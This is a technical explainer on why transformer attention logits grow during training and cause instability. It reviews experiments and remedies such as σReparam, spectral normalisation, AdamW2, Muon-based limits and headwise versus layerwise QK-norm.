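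The poor result for σReparam may not carry over to real transformers. Zhai and colleagues designed it partly to counter the large updates that Adam makes to wide matrices, and the tiny model used neither. Hong and Lee acknowledge that their study covers few architectures and that warm-up, learning-rate schedules, weight decay and gradient clipping may also affect stability.

### Tracing a rounding error to the query and key weights

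A more direct way to find the cause is to break training deliberately, repair one part of the network at a time and see which repair helps. Xie, Xie and colleagues did this with rounding errors in *One QK Channel, Many Sources* (2026). Large models usually train in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that keeps two or three significant digits. In *Why Low-Precision Transformer Training Fails* (2026), Qiu and Yao had reported that a GPT-2-style model can train normally in this format for a long time and then fail abruptly. They linked the failure to rounding errors in attention that share a structure and therefore add up instead of cancelling.

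Xie and colleagues reproduced the failure in the smallest GPT-2 model and traced it to the running totals in FlashAttention, which saves memory by processing the keys in blocks. Standard versions keep these totals in 32-bit numbers, but the version they studied stored them in bfloat16. A run counted as failed if its loss rose more than 1.5 nats above its previous minimum and never came back to within 0.75 nats of it. All six runs with bfloat16 totals failed within 1,400 steps, while one run with 32-bit totals was still stable after more than 100,000 steps.

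They then left the faulty attention in place and computed each gradient twice, with and without the fault. At every step, they used the fault-free gradient for only one part of the network. Using it for the query and key weights prevented failure in all eight runs, which covered four architectures. When they used it for the feed-forward layers instead, seven runs failed and the other got stuck at a high loss.

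This could simply mean that the fault started in attention, so in new runs they left attention working normally and instead rounded the weight gradients in selected layers to four bits. When they rounded only the gradients of the feed-forward layers or only those of the value weights, the query weights still grew out of control, and all four runs failed. Adding QK-norm, which brings queries and keys to a standard length, prevented failure in all four cases, even though the rounding continued.

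The errors were harmful because they kept pushing in the same direction. In the experiments on attention, Xie and colleagues altered the error before adding it to the gradient. The original error caused all five runs to fail. None of four runs failed when they flipped the signs of its entries at random, and random noise of the same size was also harmless. Even multiplying each head's error by a single random sign at every step prevented failure in both runs they tried, which suggests that an error has to keep its sign from step to step to do damage.

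### Blocking growth in the leading directions

Xie and colleagues next tested whether the growth of the query and key weights causes the failure or merely accompanies it. At each training step, they found the three directions that each query and key matrix stretched most, removed the part of the update that would change the stretching along them, and scaled the rest up to the full update's original size. For comparison, they removed an equally large part of the update from other directions, removed three random directions, or shrank the whole update.

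All these runs had four-bit rounding, either in every layer or only in the query and key gradients:

| Change to each update | Spectral norm of the query matrix | Runs that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the three leading directions | 11–15 | 0 of 4 |
| Remove an equally large part elsewhere | 237–491 | 2 of 4 |
| Remove three random directions | 425–613 | 4 of 4 |
| Shrink the whole update | — | 4 of 4 |

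The two surviving runs in the second row had rounding only in the query and key gradients. Their weights had already grown out of control by the end of training, at about 16,000 steps. When Xie and colleagues repeated this condition with a schedule twice as long, all four runs failed. In a model with 350 million parameters, removing the leading directions again prevented failure, while removing an equal amount elsewhere did not.

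This is strong evidence that growth along a few directions of the query and key weights drives the failure. The equal-energy comparison shows that not just any reduction of the same size would have helped. However, all the main runs used a high learning rate without weight decay, which would normally shrink the weights, and the faults were introduced deliberately. Instability with other causes may not involve the same kind of weight growth.

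### Rescuing a run midway

QK-norm can also save a run that is already going wrong. Xie and colleagues built a controller called QK-Guard that leaves attention unchanged until the logits become too large. At regular intervals, it runs the model on four fixed validation texts, finds each query's largest logit and averages these values within each layer. Once the average in any layer exceeds 30, it switches on QK-norm permanently.

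Both unguarded GPT-2 runs with the faulty FlashAttention failed, while all six guarded runs finished with losses within 0.03 nats of runs that had used QK-norm from the start. Xie and colleagues also trained six pairs of models with rotary position encoding, a common way to represent each token's position in a transformer. In each pair, only the unguarded model failed. Thresholds from 10 to 100 all worked for two different faults.

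Some other changes made at the same point in training also worked. Rescaling the queries and keys whenever they were long enough to produce a logit above 30 rescued all four runs that Xie and colleagues tried. In a model with 350 million parameters, switching to 32-bit running totals, which removes the original error, also rescued training. Cutting the learning rate tenfold did not help, and neither did Qiu and Yao's remedy, which corrects the rounding bias but leaves the queries, keys and logits unchanged.

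### Large weights, large gradients or low entropy?

Large query and key weights do not break training if something limits the logits. In one run that QK-norm had saved from failure, the spectral norm of the query matrix kept rising but the loss stayed healthy. In other runs with QK-norm, the norm reached 65 to 72 by step 200,000 without failure, though some unprotected runs had failed at much lower values. The damage must therefore come from an effect that large weights have on attention.

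Low entropy is one possible cause. Xie and colleagues did not report attention entropy, but one of their experiments is relevant. When the logits became too large, they passed each logit s through 30 tanh(s/30), which keeps it between −30 and 30. This saved all four runs, but the cap alone would not prevent one-hot attention. Two logits can still differ by 60, and a gap of 11.5 is enough to put 99% of the weight on one of 1,000 keys. A cap of 8 also worked, and it still allows a gap of 16.

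The cap also shrinks the gradient that reaches the queries and keys, because the tanh curve is nearly flat for large inputs. At a logit of 300, the cap multiplies the gradient by less than a hundred-millionth. Xie and colleagues therefore tried a version that capped the logits in the same way but passed the gradient back as if there were no cap. At the moment of the switch, this version gave exactly the same attention weights, and so the same entropy, as the ordinary cap, but all four runs failed.

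In these models, changing the gradient determined whether a run survived, even though the attention weights were identical at the switch. But in the failing version, the gradient no longer matches the function the network computes. It can keep lengthening queries and keys even when this no longer changes the logits, and the mismatch may itself have caused the failure. We also learn little from the experiment about what happened to entropy after the switch. Settling whether low entropy itself breaks training would require a run with low entropy but well-behaved gradients, and some successful training runs fit that description.

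### Sharp attention in healthy runs

Attention normally becomes sharper as a model learns. In the stable vision transformer that Zhai and colleagues trained with σReparam, entropy was higher than in the baseline but still fell throughout training. Unlike in the failed runs, the decline was smooth, and entropy stayed well above zero.

Attention sharpens partly because heads learn specific jobs. In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) followed a two-layer language model with about three million parameters. Between steps 6,500 and 8,500, two heads in the first layer increasingly attended to the previous token. By step 17,000, two heads in the second layer had become induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and attend to the token that followed it. Together, these heads let the model continue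 patterns from earlier in the text. Both jobs require a head to put much of its weight on one token, and the model's use of context improved as the heads developed.

Hoogland and colleagues also trained a small transformer to solve regression problems from examples in its input. Near the end of the stage in which it learned to use these examples, the attention of several heads settled into concentrated patterns that no longer depended on the input. These heads looked more like heads that had stopped selecting anything, yet the model kept improving on typical inputs. It later got worse on unusually large inputs, but they did not trace this to the heads.

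Large logits can also occur without failure. Xie and colleagues trained one GPT-2 model without deliberately introducing a fault, and its logits passed the QK-Guard threshold of 30. The run stayed stable to its end at almost 10,000 steps, but its validation loss was 3.60, compared with 3.37 for a matching run in which QK-Guard switched on QK-norm at step 5,000. Overly large logits may therefore slow learning even in stable runs.

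### When every token attends to the same few keys

The harm from sharp attention may depend on whether different queries attend to different keys. The relevant measure is the rank of the attention matrix, which is the number of linearly independent rows. The matrix has full rank if each token attends only to itself, but it has rank one if all tokens attend only to the same key, in which case every token receives the same value vector.

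Qi and colleagues found two kinds of entropy collapse in vision transformers. In what they call benign collapse, the attention matrix was close to the identity and entropy was almost zero, but training continued normally. The layer applied a linear transformation to each token without mixing information between tokens. In malignant collapse, the attention matrix had low rank and was sparse, with nearly all its entries close to zero. These models usually crashed.

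They traced the difference to the query-key matrix. To see how evenly it stretches different directions, they calculated what share of its total squared singular values belongs to the s largest:

SEC(s) = (σ₁² + … + σₛ²) / (σ₁² + … + σ_d²)

Here d is the size of the head, which is 64 in the vision transformer. In a model that trained successfully, the singular values were spread over all the available directions. In a crashed model, they were concentrated almost entirely in fewer than ten.

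Qi and colleagues describe a cycle that could produce this state. The gradient of the query-key matrix combines products of token vectors, so if those vectors are nearly parallel, it can change the matrix in only a few directions. These directions come to dominate the logits, and many tokens then attend to the same keys and receive similar outputs, which makes the token vectors entering the next layer even more alike. Qi and colleagues prove that nearly parallel token vectors and a few very large singular values together make the attention matrix sparse and low-rank with high probability.

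To interrupt the cycle, they modified AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay. The modified optimiser, AdamW2, compares the spectral norm of each weight matrix W with that of its proposed update Δ. It reduces the learning rate η whenever necessary to ensure that

η‖Δ‖ ≤ τ‖W‖

The constant τ is about 0.005. The spectral norm of a sum is at most the sum of the spectral norms, so the gradient update can't increase a matrix's spectral norm by more than 0.5% in one step. Doubling the norm would take at least 139 steps.

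Models trained with AdamW2 and no warm-up performed about as well as models trained with AdamW and a long warm-up. One vision transformer reached 80.6% accuracy with AdamW2 and 80.2% with AdamW, and a small GPT model's loss was 2.840 with AdamW2 and 2.848 with AdamW. Without warm-up, training with AdamW crashed. This supports the idea that sudden weight growth is dangerous, but AdamW2 limits the growth of every weight matrix, so the result doesn't show that the low rank of the attention matrix caused the crashes.

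When every query in a head attends mostly to an attention sink, the head's attention matrix is also sparse and approximately low-rank, yet such heads are common in healthy language models. The sink's value vector is usually close to zero, so attending to it barely makes the tokens more alike. A low-rank attention matrix may be harmful only when the key that the queries share has a large value vector.

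### Rank collapse

The similarity between tokens in Qi and colleagues' crashed models is a form of rank collapse, which researchers usually associate with attention that is too broad. Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas highlighted the problem in 2021. Each attention output is a weighted average of value vectors, and averaging tends to make tokens more alike. With uniform attention and no mask, all tokens receive the same output after a single layer. Skip connections, which add each layer's input to its output, slow this process.

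Zhai and colleagues contrasted rank collapse with entropy collapse, but the two occur together in malignant collapse, where each token's attention is narrow and all tokens attend to keys from the same small set.

Rank collapse doesn't necessarily stop a model from working either. Masumura and Taki (2025), in *On the Role of Hidden States of Modern Hopfield Network in Transformer*, measured the angles between token vectors in a trained GPT-2 model with 350 million parameters. In the middle and final layers, the most common cosine similarity was 1, so many tokens pointed in almost the same direction. The model still reached a perplexity of 20.85. When they combined each layer's logits with a running average of the logits from earlier layers, tokens became much less alike and perplexity fell to 19.61. This suggests that the similarity between tokens had made the model somewhat less accurate.

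In *Self-attention Networks Localize When QK-eigenspectrum Concentrates* (2024), Bao, Hataya and Karakida linked rank collapse and entropy collapse to the eigenvalues of the query-key matrix, the factors by which the matrix scales the directions it leaves unchanged. They found that attention becomes localised when these eigenvalues vary little, and that this avoids both kinds of collapse. By their account, localised attention can be a healthy state between uniform and collapsed attention.

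This only appears to contradict Qi and colleagues, who attribute the crashes to concentration, because the two studies use that word in nearly opposite senses. Bao and colleagues call the spectrum concentrated when the eigenvalues are close to one another, while Qi and colleagues call it concentrated when a few singular values are much larger than the rest. Both results favour a query-key matrix whose main directions have similar strength.

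Bao and colleagues associate entropy collapse with learning plateaus, while Hong and Lee associate it with exploding gradients. Both can happen in the same network. When nearly all of a query's attention is on one key, softmax hardly responds to small changes in the logits, so that query provides almost no learning signal. When two keys share the attention about equally, softmax responds strongly, and large query and key weights amplify the gradient further. Average entropy can be close to zero in both cases if only a few queries split their attention between two keys, so it is a poor predictor of which failure will occur.

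## How does spectral reparameterisation limit attention sharpness?

Spectral reparameterisation (σReparam) slows the growth of weight matrices without limiting their size. Each matrix has a single learned number that sets the most it can stretch a vector, and training can change that number only gradually. Attention can still become one-hot, but the logits are less likely to surge within a few steps. In 2023 experiments by Zhai and colleagues, the method prevented most of the divergences that occurred in ordinary transformers, but it sometimes reduced accuracy.

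### The algorithm

For each weight matrix W, the network computes

Ŵ = (γ / σ(W)) · W

and uses Ŵ in place of W. Here σ(W) is the spectral norm of W, and γ is a learned number that usually starts at 1. Dividing W by its spectral norm gives a matrix with norm 1, so the norm of Ŵ is γ. Zhai and colleagues found that performance depended little on which matrices they treated this way. They chose all the linear layers, not just the queries and keys, because this was simplest.

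Computing the exact spectral norm at every step would be slow, so they estimate it by power iteration. The program stores two vectors for each matrix, u and v, which start as random vectors of length 1. Every training step then includes the following:

1. Multiply v by W and rescale the result to length 1. This is the new u.
2. Multiply u by the transpose of W and rescale the result to length 1. This is the new v.
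3. Estimate σ(W) as uᵀWv.
4. Multiply W by γ/σ(W) to get Ŵ.

The multiplications turn v towards the direction that W stretches most. If W stretches one direction by 2 and another by 1, each round quadruples the first component of v relative to the second. The weights change little between steps, so the stored vectors stay nearly correct and one round per step is enough. Extra rounds made no difference to performance. Any remaining error makes the estimate too low, so the true norm of Ŵ can be slightly above γ. The calculation typically needs 32-bit numbers to be stable.

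Training treats u and v as constants but does take the gradient through the estimate of σ(W). If G is the gradient of the loss with respect to Ŵ, the gradient with respect to W is

(γ/σ(W)) · (G − (⟨G, W⟩/σ(W)) uvᵀ)

where ⟨G, W⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries. The inner product of this gradient with W is zero, because rescaling W has no effect on Ŵ. W therefore determines only the relative strengths of the directions, and γ sets the overall scale.

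After training, Ŵ can be computed once and stored as an ordinary weight matrix, so the finished model needs no extra computation. Training can be slower, although Zhai and colleagues describe the method as having no overhead. Their translation model took 2,200 milliseconds per step with σReparam and 1,700 with ordinary layer normalisation, which rescales each token's vector to a standard mean and variance. In speech recognition, both versions took 450 milliseconds per step.

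### Slower growth without a ceiling

σReparam doesn't restrict what the network can represent. To reproduce any nonzero matrix A from an ordinary network, set W = A and γ = σ(A). What changes is how quickly training can reach a matrix with a large norm.

Adam moves each learned number by roughly the learning rate at every step, so at a learning rate of 0.001, γ takes about 1,000 steps to grow from 1 to 2. In an ordinary matrix of width 4,096, a noise-free update has a spectral norm of at least 64 times the learning rate. If every update stretched the matrix further in the same direction, its spectral norm could grow from 1 to 2 in about 16 steps. Real updates are noisy and change direction, so the difference is smaller in practice.

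γ can keep growing for as long as this reduces the loss, and even γ = 1 allows nearly one-hot attention. Suppose that each token's vector has 768 entries of typical size 1, so its length is about 28, and that each head has d = 64. Query and key matrices with spectral norm 1 can produce vectors up to this length, so logits can reach 768/8 = 96, far more than is needed for nearly one-hot attention. However, random matrices with spectral norm 1 give logits of only about 0.25, so attention starts out almost uniform. It becomes sharp only if training aligns the weights with particular tokens, increases γ or lengthens the token vectors, whose length σReparam does not control.

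The starting value of γ matters too. In vision models, Zhai and colleagues set it to the spectral norm of the initial weights. In other models, this gave values above 1 that caused training to diverge or fail to start.

### Plain spectral normalisation

Spectral normalisation, an older method, also divides each matrix by its spectral norm but has no learned γ, so every matrix keeps a spectral norm of 1 throughout training. A vision transformer with this constraint trained stably but reached 69.8% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 82.2% for the best σReparam model of the same size.

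The 82.2% model trained for 300 epochs with warm-up, weight decay and a gradually falling learning rate, whereas the model with spectral normalisation trained for 250 epochs with a simpler schedule and neither warm-up nor weight decay. When Zhai and colleagues used this simpler recipe with σReparam, accuracy was 81.9%, so the learned scalar still seems to add about 12 percentage points.

The gap was even larger in speech recognition. On the cleaner of two test sets, the model with spectral normalisation got 42.4% of words wrong, compared with 6.8% for the σReparam model. Adding layer normalisation after each block reduced the spectral normalisation model's error to 20.4%. Layer normalisation has learned scales, which may partly make up for the missing γ.

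### Results on images

Zhai and colleagues started with a well-tuned vision transformer and tried all eight combinations of two learning rates, two batch sizes, and training with or without warm-up. Seven of the combinations diverged. With σReparam, all eight converged and averaged 81.4% accuracy, even without layer normalisation, which usually helps stabilise training.

The simpler recipe worked almost as well as a carefully tuned one. With σReparam, the standard-size model reached 81.9% in 250 epochs, while an ordinary transformer reached 82.1% in 300. σReparam did slightly better in two larger models, with 82.4% against 81.5% and 81.1% against 80.9%, though the number of epochs again differed.

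The σReparam model had higher attention entropy, which fell smoothly, and lower spectral norms in its attention weights than the ordinary model. The ordinary model also trained successfully, with a lower learning rate, longer warm-up and stronger weight decay than the model whose entropy had collapsed when Zhai and colleagues doubled its learning rate. The curves therefore show that σReparam keeps attention broader even compared with a successful run. They don't show that broader attention makes training stable, because σReparam also changes every other linear layer.

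To test self-supervised learning, Zhai and colleagues used SimCLR, which trains a network on unlabelled images to give similar outputs for altered versions of the same picture. They ran each of four versions ten times. σReparam without layer normalisation was the most stable. With layer normalisation, some runs became unstable but recovered faster than those without σReparam. In longer runs, a simple classifier trained on the learned features had the following accuracy in the best run of each version:

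| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 72.4% |
| Frozen patch layer | 74.4% |
| σReparam | 73.7% |
| σReparam with layer normalisation | 74.5% |

In the best case, freezing the layer that turns image patches into tokens worked almost as well as σReparam, but fewer runs went wrong with σReparam.

### Translation and speech

The translation experiments show most clearly what σReparam can and can't fix. Zhai and colleagues trained English–German models with equal numbers of encoder and decoder layers, training each configuration three times. They placed layer normalisation either before or after each block, and also tried DeepNorm, which normalises after each block and rescales the skip connections to help very deep models train. The table gives the number of failed runs and the average BLEU score of the successful runs. BLEU measures overlap with human translations.

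| Model | 18 + 18 layers | 50 + 50 layers | 100 + 100 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalisation before | 0 failed, 28.8 | 0 failed, 28.5 | 0 failed, 28.3 |
| Normalisation after | 1 failed, 29.0 | 3 failed | 3 failed |
| Normalisation after, with σReparam | 0 failed, 28.7 | 0 failed, 28.5 | 3 failed |
| DeepNorm | 0 failed, 29.2 | 0 failed, 29.2 | 2 failed, 29.2 |
| DeepNorm with σReparam | 0 failed, 28.6 | 0 failed, 28.3 | 0 failed, 28.0 |

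σReparam prevented both DeepNorm failures at 100 layers, and entropy stayed well above zero. It did not rescue the 100-layer models with ordinary normalisation after each block, because their gradients vanished. Only a careful choice of the initial weight scale solved that problem.

σReparam prevented every training failure, but at 50 and 100 layers DeepNorm scored about one BLEU point lower with it than without it. Zhai and colleagues tuned little besides the learning rate, so more tuning might narrow the gap. Moving layer normalisation in front of each block also prevented every failure, and at 100 layers it gave a slightly higher score than DeepNorm with σReparam. None of the 100-layer models beat the 18-layer DeepNorm model.

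In speech recognition, σReparam worked best together with layer normalisation, and its main benefit was easier training. After training on 100 hours of recorded books, a 36-layer model got 18.0% of words wrong on the harder test set with both methods, 21.0% with σReparam alone and 17.8% with layer normalisation alone. The combination tolerated a wider range of learning rates and could be trained without an adaptive optimiser such as Adam, with an error rate of 18.7%. With about 1,000 hours of speech, adding σReparam raised the best error rate from 6.9% to 7.0%.

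### Language models

In the original language-modelling experiment, which was small by current standards, Zhai and colleagues trained a 32-layer model on the 103 million tokens of WikiText-103, in blocks of 512. With σReparam replacing all the layer normalisation, the model reached a validation perplexity of 17.9 with mild weight decay and 18.5 without it, compared with 18.1 for the ordinary model. The ordinary model never became unstable, so the experiment shows that σReparam is compatible with language modelling but not that it prevents collapse there.

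In *Methods of improving LLM training stability*, Rybakov, Chrzanowski and colleagues (2024) trained an 830-million-parameter language model at increasingly high learning rates, with one run per setting. The ordinary model converged at 0.006 and diverged at 0.008. σReparam converged at 0.02 but diverged at 0.04, where QK-norm and soft-capping both still converged. They compared perplexity only for methods that converged at 0.04, so their results don't show how σReparam affects quality at a normal learning rate.

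Published examples from 2025 or 2026 of σReparam in large language models are hard to find. Three of its inventors later worked on *Theory, Analysis, and Best Practices for Sigmoid Self-Attention* (2024), which used QK-norm in a one-billion-parameter language model. More recent spectral-norm methods limit the updates or the weights in other ways.

### Limits on the updates

Muon, an optimiser now common in language-model training, makes all the singular values of an update roughly equal. In its basic form, this keeps the update's spectral norm at or below the learning rate η. If weight decay also shrinks the weights at rate λ, their norm w can grow only until

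w = (1 − λη)w + η

which gives w = 1/λ, as Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) explain in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*.

For λ = 0.1, the ceiling is 10, which is too loose to guarantee moderate logits. In the earlier example with 768-entry tokens, query and key matrices with a norm of 10 would allow a logit of 9,600. Still, *Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints* (2025) found that Muon controlled the singular values of query and key matrices better than AdamW did in a LLaMA model with 0.5 billion parameters.

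Other methods add a limit to an existing optimiser. *Enhancing LLM Training via Spectral Clipping* (2026) reports that clipping the singular values of updates gave smaller weight norms in language models with up to 1.5 billion parameters. Qi and colleagues' AdamW2 limits each update relative to the current weights. It also worked in two Swin transformers, a type of vision model, where its accuracy without warm-up was within 0.15 percentage points of AdamW's with warm-up. The limit never took effect in the later epochs of the runs where Qi and colleagues varied it.

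### Limits on the weights

A direct way to cap a weight matrix's norm is to reduce every singular value above a threshold and leave the rest unchanged. *Scaling Makes It Possible* (2026), a study of language models, does this after each AdamW step. Unlike σReparam, this cap prevents the network from using matrices with larger norms.

Newhouse and colleagues tested how much such limits reduce performance. They removed layer normalisation, QK-norm and soft-capping from a 145-million-parameter language model and divided the logits by d instead of √d. Without a limit on the weights, the model diverged. They then limited each weight matrix's spectral norm, adjusted for the matrix's shape. When this adjusted norm is 1, the typical size of the output's entries can't exceed that of the input's.

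| Limit on the norm | Training tokens | Next-token accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 billion | 21.2% |
| 8 | 0.7 billion | 36.5% |
| 16 | 2.8 billion | 39.5% |
| Standard model, no limit | 0.7 billion | 39.4% |

The row for a limit of 8 shows the best of three ways to enforce that limit. All the models with a limit trained stably, but they matched the standard model only with a loose limit and four times as many tokens.

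The tightest limit may make sharp attention impossible. Suppose the entries of each head's queries and keys have a typical size of at most 1 and nothing scales up the logits afterwards. Dividing their dot products by d then keeps every logit between −1 and 1, so none of 1,000 keys can receive more than about 0.7% of the attention weight. This could explain part of the drop in accuracy, but the limit also applies to all the other layers, which may also contribute.

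Spectral norms vary widely between trained models, which suggests that one limit might not suit them all. *Rank-Aware Spectral Bounds on Attention Logits for Stable Low-Precision Training* (2026) reports an average spectral norm of 4.9 for the query-key matrices in Mistral-7B and 584 for those in Llama-2-70B. Within Llama-2-70B, the norm ranges from 265 to 1,786 across layers. The comparison between models is rough because the normalisation before attention has learned scales that also affect the logits.

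*Controlled LLM Training on Spectral Sphere* (Xie, Luo and colleagues, 2026) goes further and fixes the norm of every hidden weight matrix, treating each head's query, key and value matrices separately. Its Spectral Sphere Optimizer rescales each matrix to a chosen norm, then applies an update that, to a first approximation, leaves this norm unchanged. A simpler version, MuonSphere, does the same rescaling but uses Muon's updates.

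They compared four optimisers on a 1.7-billion-parameter language model trained on 100 billion tokens:

| Optimiser | Average benchmark accuracy | Time per step relative to Muon |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 54.8% | −2% |
| Muon | 55.3% | — |
| MuonSphere | 56.2% | +1% |
| Spectral Sphere | 56.4% | +11% |

MuonSphere did nearly as well as the full method, so most of the gain over Muon came from fixing the norm. Spectral Sphere also had the lowest loss in a model with eight billion parameters, with about one billion active per token, and in a 200-layer model where AdamW's loss spiked frequently.

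Fixed norms did not hurt these models as plain spectral normalisation hurt Zhai and colleagues' vision transformer. One likely reason is that the 1.7-billion-parameter model kept both RMSNorm and QK-norm, whose learned scales can still increase the logits. It is hard to tell how much the weight constraint itself affects attention, because QK-norm alone would have stopped larger query and key weights from producing larger logits, and Xie, Luo and colleagues did not report attention entropy.

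## How does normalising queries and keys limit attention sharpness?

Query-key normalisation (QK-norm) gives every query and key a standard length, so larger weights no longer produce larger logits. Training can then sharpen attention only by turning queries towards particular keys or by increasing learned scaling factors that all tokens share. These changes can still make attention one-hot. The drawback is that a token can no longer sharpen its attention by lengthening its query, or attract more attention by lengthening its key.

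### From cosine similarity to RMSNorm

QK-norm began as a way to improve translation for languages with little training data. Henry, Dachapally and colleagues (2020), in *Query-Key Normalization for Transformers*, divided each head's queries and keys by their lengths, which turns the dot product into the cosine of the angle between them. They then multiplied it by a learned number g:

zᵢⱼ = g · cos θᵢⱼ

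Cosines alone would keep attention too broad. Even if one of 72 keys had a cosine of 1 and the others had cosines of −1, it would get only 9% of the weight. Henry and colleagues therefore started g at log₂(L² − L), where L is the 97.5th percentile of sequence length in the training data. For L = 72, g starts at about 12.3. A key with a cosine of 1 then gets 99.97% of the weight if the other cosines are 0.

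"Query-Key Normalization for Transformers" addresses overly sharp attention rather than diverging training runs. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so it gives 760, 752 and 750 the same weights as 12, 4 and 2, with 99.96% on the first key, although 760 is only about 1% larger than 752. The paper suggests that this may stop heads from learning to spread their attention. Its model scored 0.93 BLEU points higher than the baseline on average over five language pairs. Almost half of the total gain came from the smallest dataset, Galician to English, and the model also used a different normalisation outside attention, so normalising queries and keys may not account for the whole gain.

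Djolonga, Mustafa and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters*, used QK-norm to stabilise training. They first trained models with around eight billion parameters, about twice as many as the largest earlier dense vision transformer. Without QK-norm, at a learning rate of 0.001, the loss fell at first but was rising steadily within 2,000 steps. The attention logits passed 50,000, and the attention weights became almost one-hot. Adding QK-norm prevented this divergence in an eight-billion-parameter model. They then used QK-norm in the 22-billion-parameter model, which trained for 177,000 steps with a peak learning rate of 0.001. They did not report a run of that model without QK-norm, so the direct evidence for its effect comes from the eight-billion-parameter model.

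Researchers had previously lowered the learning rate from 0.001 to 0.0004 for larger vision transformers. With QK-norm, training remained stable at 0.001, and the advantage over models trained the old way grew with model size. Djolonga and colleagues think the higher learning rate explains this growing advantage, although the models with QK-norm also used lower numerical precision.

They applied layer normalisation to the queries and keys but left out two of its usual steps, subtracting the mean and adding a learned constant. What remains is RMSNorm, the form in OLMo 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3:

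RMSNorm(x) = γ ⊙ x / √((1/d) Σᵢ xᵢ² + ε)

Here γ is a vector of learned gains, ⊙ multiplies entry by entry, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If every gain is 1, the result has length √d instead of 1. The network still divides the dot product by √d afterwards.

### Which models use it

The Qwen 3 report gives stable training as the reason for adding QK-norm, according to *The novelty exposed* (Türkoğlu, 2026), a study of technical reports on open models. In the reference code, Qwen 3's attention differs from Llama's by only two added lines and two changed ones, apart from an optional attention window that is off by default. Gemma 3 uses QK-norm in place of Gemma 2's soft-capping (*Gemma 3 Technical Report*, 2025). OLMo 2 introduced QK-norm to the OLMo family, and *Olmo 3* (2025) largely keeps that design. QK-norm has also become a default in vision, where *ViT-5* (2026)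 reports a modest gain in accuracy and far fewer sharp loss spikes.

Few published experiments isolate the effect of QK-norm in a large language model. Raschka considers the OLMo 2 experiment the best available in *qk norm*, but OLMo 2 also moved its layer normalisation, so the smoother training could come from either change. The two changes may depend on each other. Bertsch, Soldaini and colleagues (2026) found in *Cracks in the Foundation* that seven-billion-parameter models with normalisation after each sub-layer consistently diverged without QK-norm.

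MiniMax M2 uses a per-head variation of QK-norm. A developer told Raschka that Cohere dropped QK-norm from its Tiny Aya model because it could interact badly with long contexts.

### Normalising a layer or a head

A layer computes one long query vector for each token, then splits it into heads. Headwise QK-norm, which Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Marin 32B use, divides each head's part by that part's root mean square. Layerwise QK-norm, which OLMo 2 and 3 use, divides the whole vector by its root mean square before the split.

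Layerwise QK-norm allows a token's attention to be sharper in one head if it is less sharp in others, while headwise normalisation limits each head separately. With 32 heads of 128 entries each and gains of one, the full query and key each have 4,096 entries and a length of 64. Headwise normalisation gives each head a query and key of length 11.3, which limits its logits to 11.3 in size. Layerwise normalisation fixes only the total length, so in the extreme case one head could have the full length of 64 in both its query and its key. Its largest logit would then be 64 × 64 / √128, or 362. For any query and key, the average logit across all 32 heads still cannot exceed 11.3 in size.

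Implementations also differ in whether heads share gains. Bertsch and colleagues define the headwise version with separate gains for each head. But *QK-Normed MLA* (2026), which adapts the method to compressed keys, notes that common implementations share one set of gains across all heads. Qwen 3's reference code does this too. Sharing gains gives every head in a layer the same maximum possible logit.

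Layerwise QK-norm is slower when several GPUs share the work of each layer, because each GPU holds only part of the vector. Kim, Han and Kim (2026), in *SwiftQK*, found that QK-norm took about 30% of prompt-processing time in OLMo 2 and 3 on four GPUs, mostly because the GPUs had to exchange data. Their faster version exchanges only each GPU's sum of squares and cuts the time for QK-norm by 81–94%. Headwise QK-norm avoids the exchange as long as each head stays on one GPU.

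### How sharp attention can still become

With headwise normalisation and gains of one, every query and key has length √d, so the logit is

zᵢⱼ = √d · cos θᵢⱼ

The heads of the 22-billion-parameter vision transformer are d = 128 wide, so every logit lies between −11.3 and 11.3. A width of 256, which *ArchSpace* (2026) lists for Qwen3.5's full-attention layers, would allow logits up to 16.

How much this restricts attention depends on the number of keys. If one key has a logit of 11.3 and the other N − 1 keys have logits of 0, its weight is

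e^11.3 / (e^11.3 + N − 1)

In this case, the highest-scoring key among 1,000 gets 99% of the attention weight, and the entropy is 0.15 nats. Among 131,072 keys, roughly the longest context that Gemma 3 supports, it gets 38%, and the entropy is 7.9 nats. The same limit can therefore hardly matter for short texts but prevent a head from singling out one token in a very long text.

The top key's weight also depends on the other logits. If the other keys point in random directions, their logits have a standard deviation of about 1, and the top key's weight falls to 98% among 1,000 keys and 27% among 131,072. If they all point directly away from the query, the gap between the top logit and the others doubles to 22.6, and the top key gets more than 99.99% of the weight even among 131,072 keys. Gains of one therefore make nearly one-hot attention harder to reach in long contexts but do not rule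 it out.

Learned gains loosen the limit quickly because the query's gain and the key's gain both multiply the logit. The table assumes that all gains are equal and the other keys have logits of 0.

| Gain on queries and keys | Largest logit | Top weight among 1,000 keys | Top weight among 131,072 keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.8 | 1.7% | 0.01% |
| 1 | 11.3 | 99% | 38% |
| 1.2 | 16.3 | 99.99% | 99% |
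| 2 | 45.3 | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

Increasing the gains from 1 to 1.2 is enough to make nearly one-hot attention possible in the longer context. With Adam at a learning rate of 0.001, this could take as few as 200 steps if every step increased the gains.

Gains usually differ between entries. *DNT* (2025) writes a normalised query as √d times the gains times a vector of length 1. Applying this to the keys as well gives the general limit:

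|zᵢⱼ| ≤ √d · max |γ_Q| · max |γ_K|

The two maxima are the largest query gain and the largest key gain, so one large gain on each side can be enough to produce a large logit. If a single entry has a gain of 3 in both, vectors that point along it can have a logit of 102. Rotary position encoding does not affect the limit, because it rotates the queries and keys after normalisation without changing their lengths.

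The scaling affects how large logits can be at the start of training. *IMU-1* (2026) replaces the gains with one learned number that starts at 1 and doesn't divide by √d, so with heads of width 128, logits could reach 128 from the start. Qwen3-Next uses a zero-centred version, which stores each gain as its difference from one. Weight decay on these differences would pull the gains towards one, instead of towards zero as in the ordinary version.

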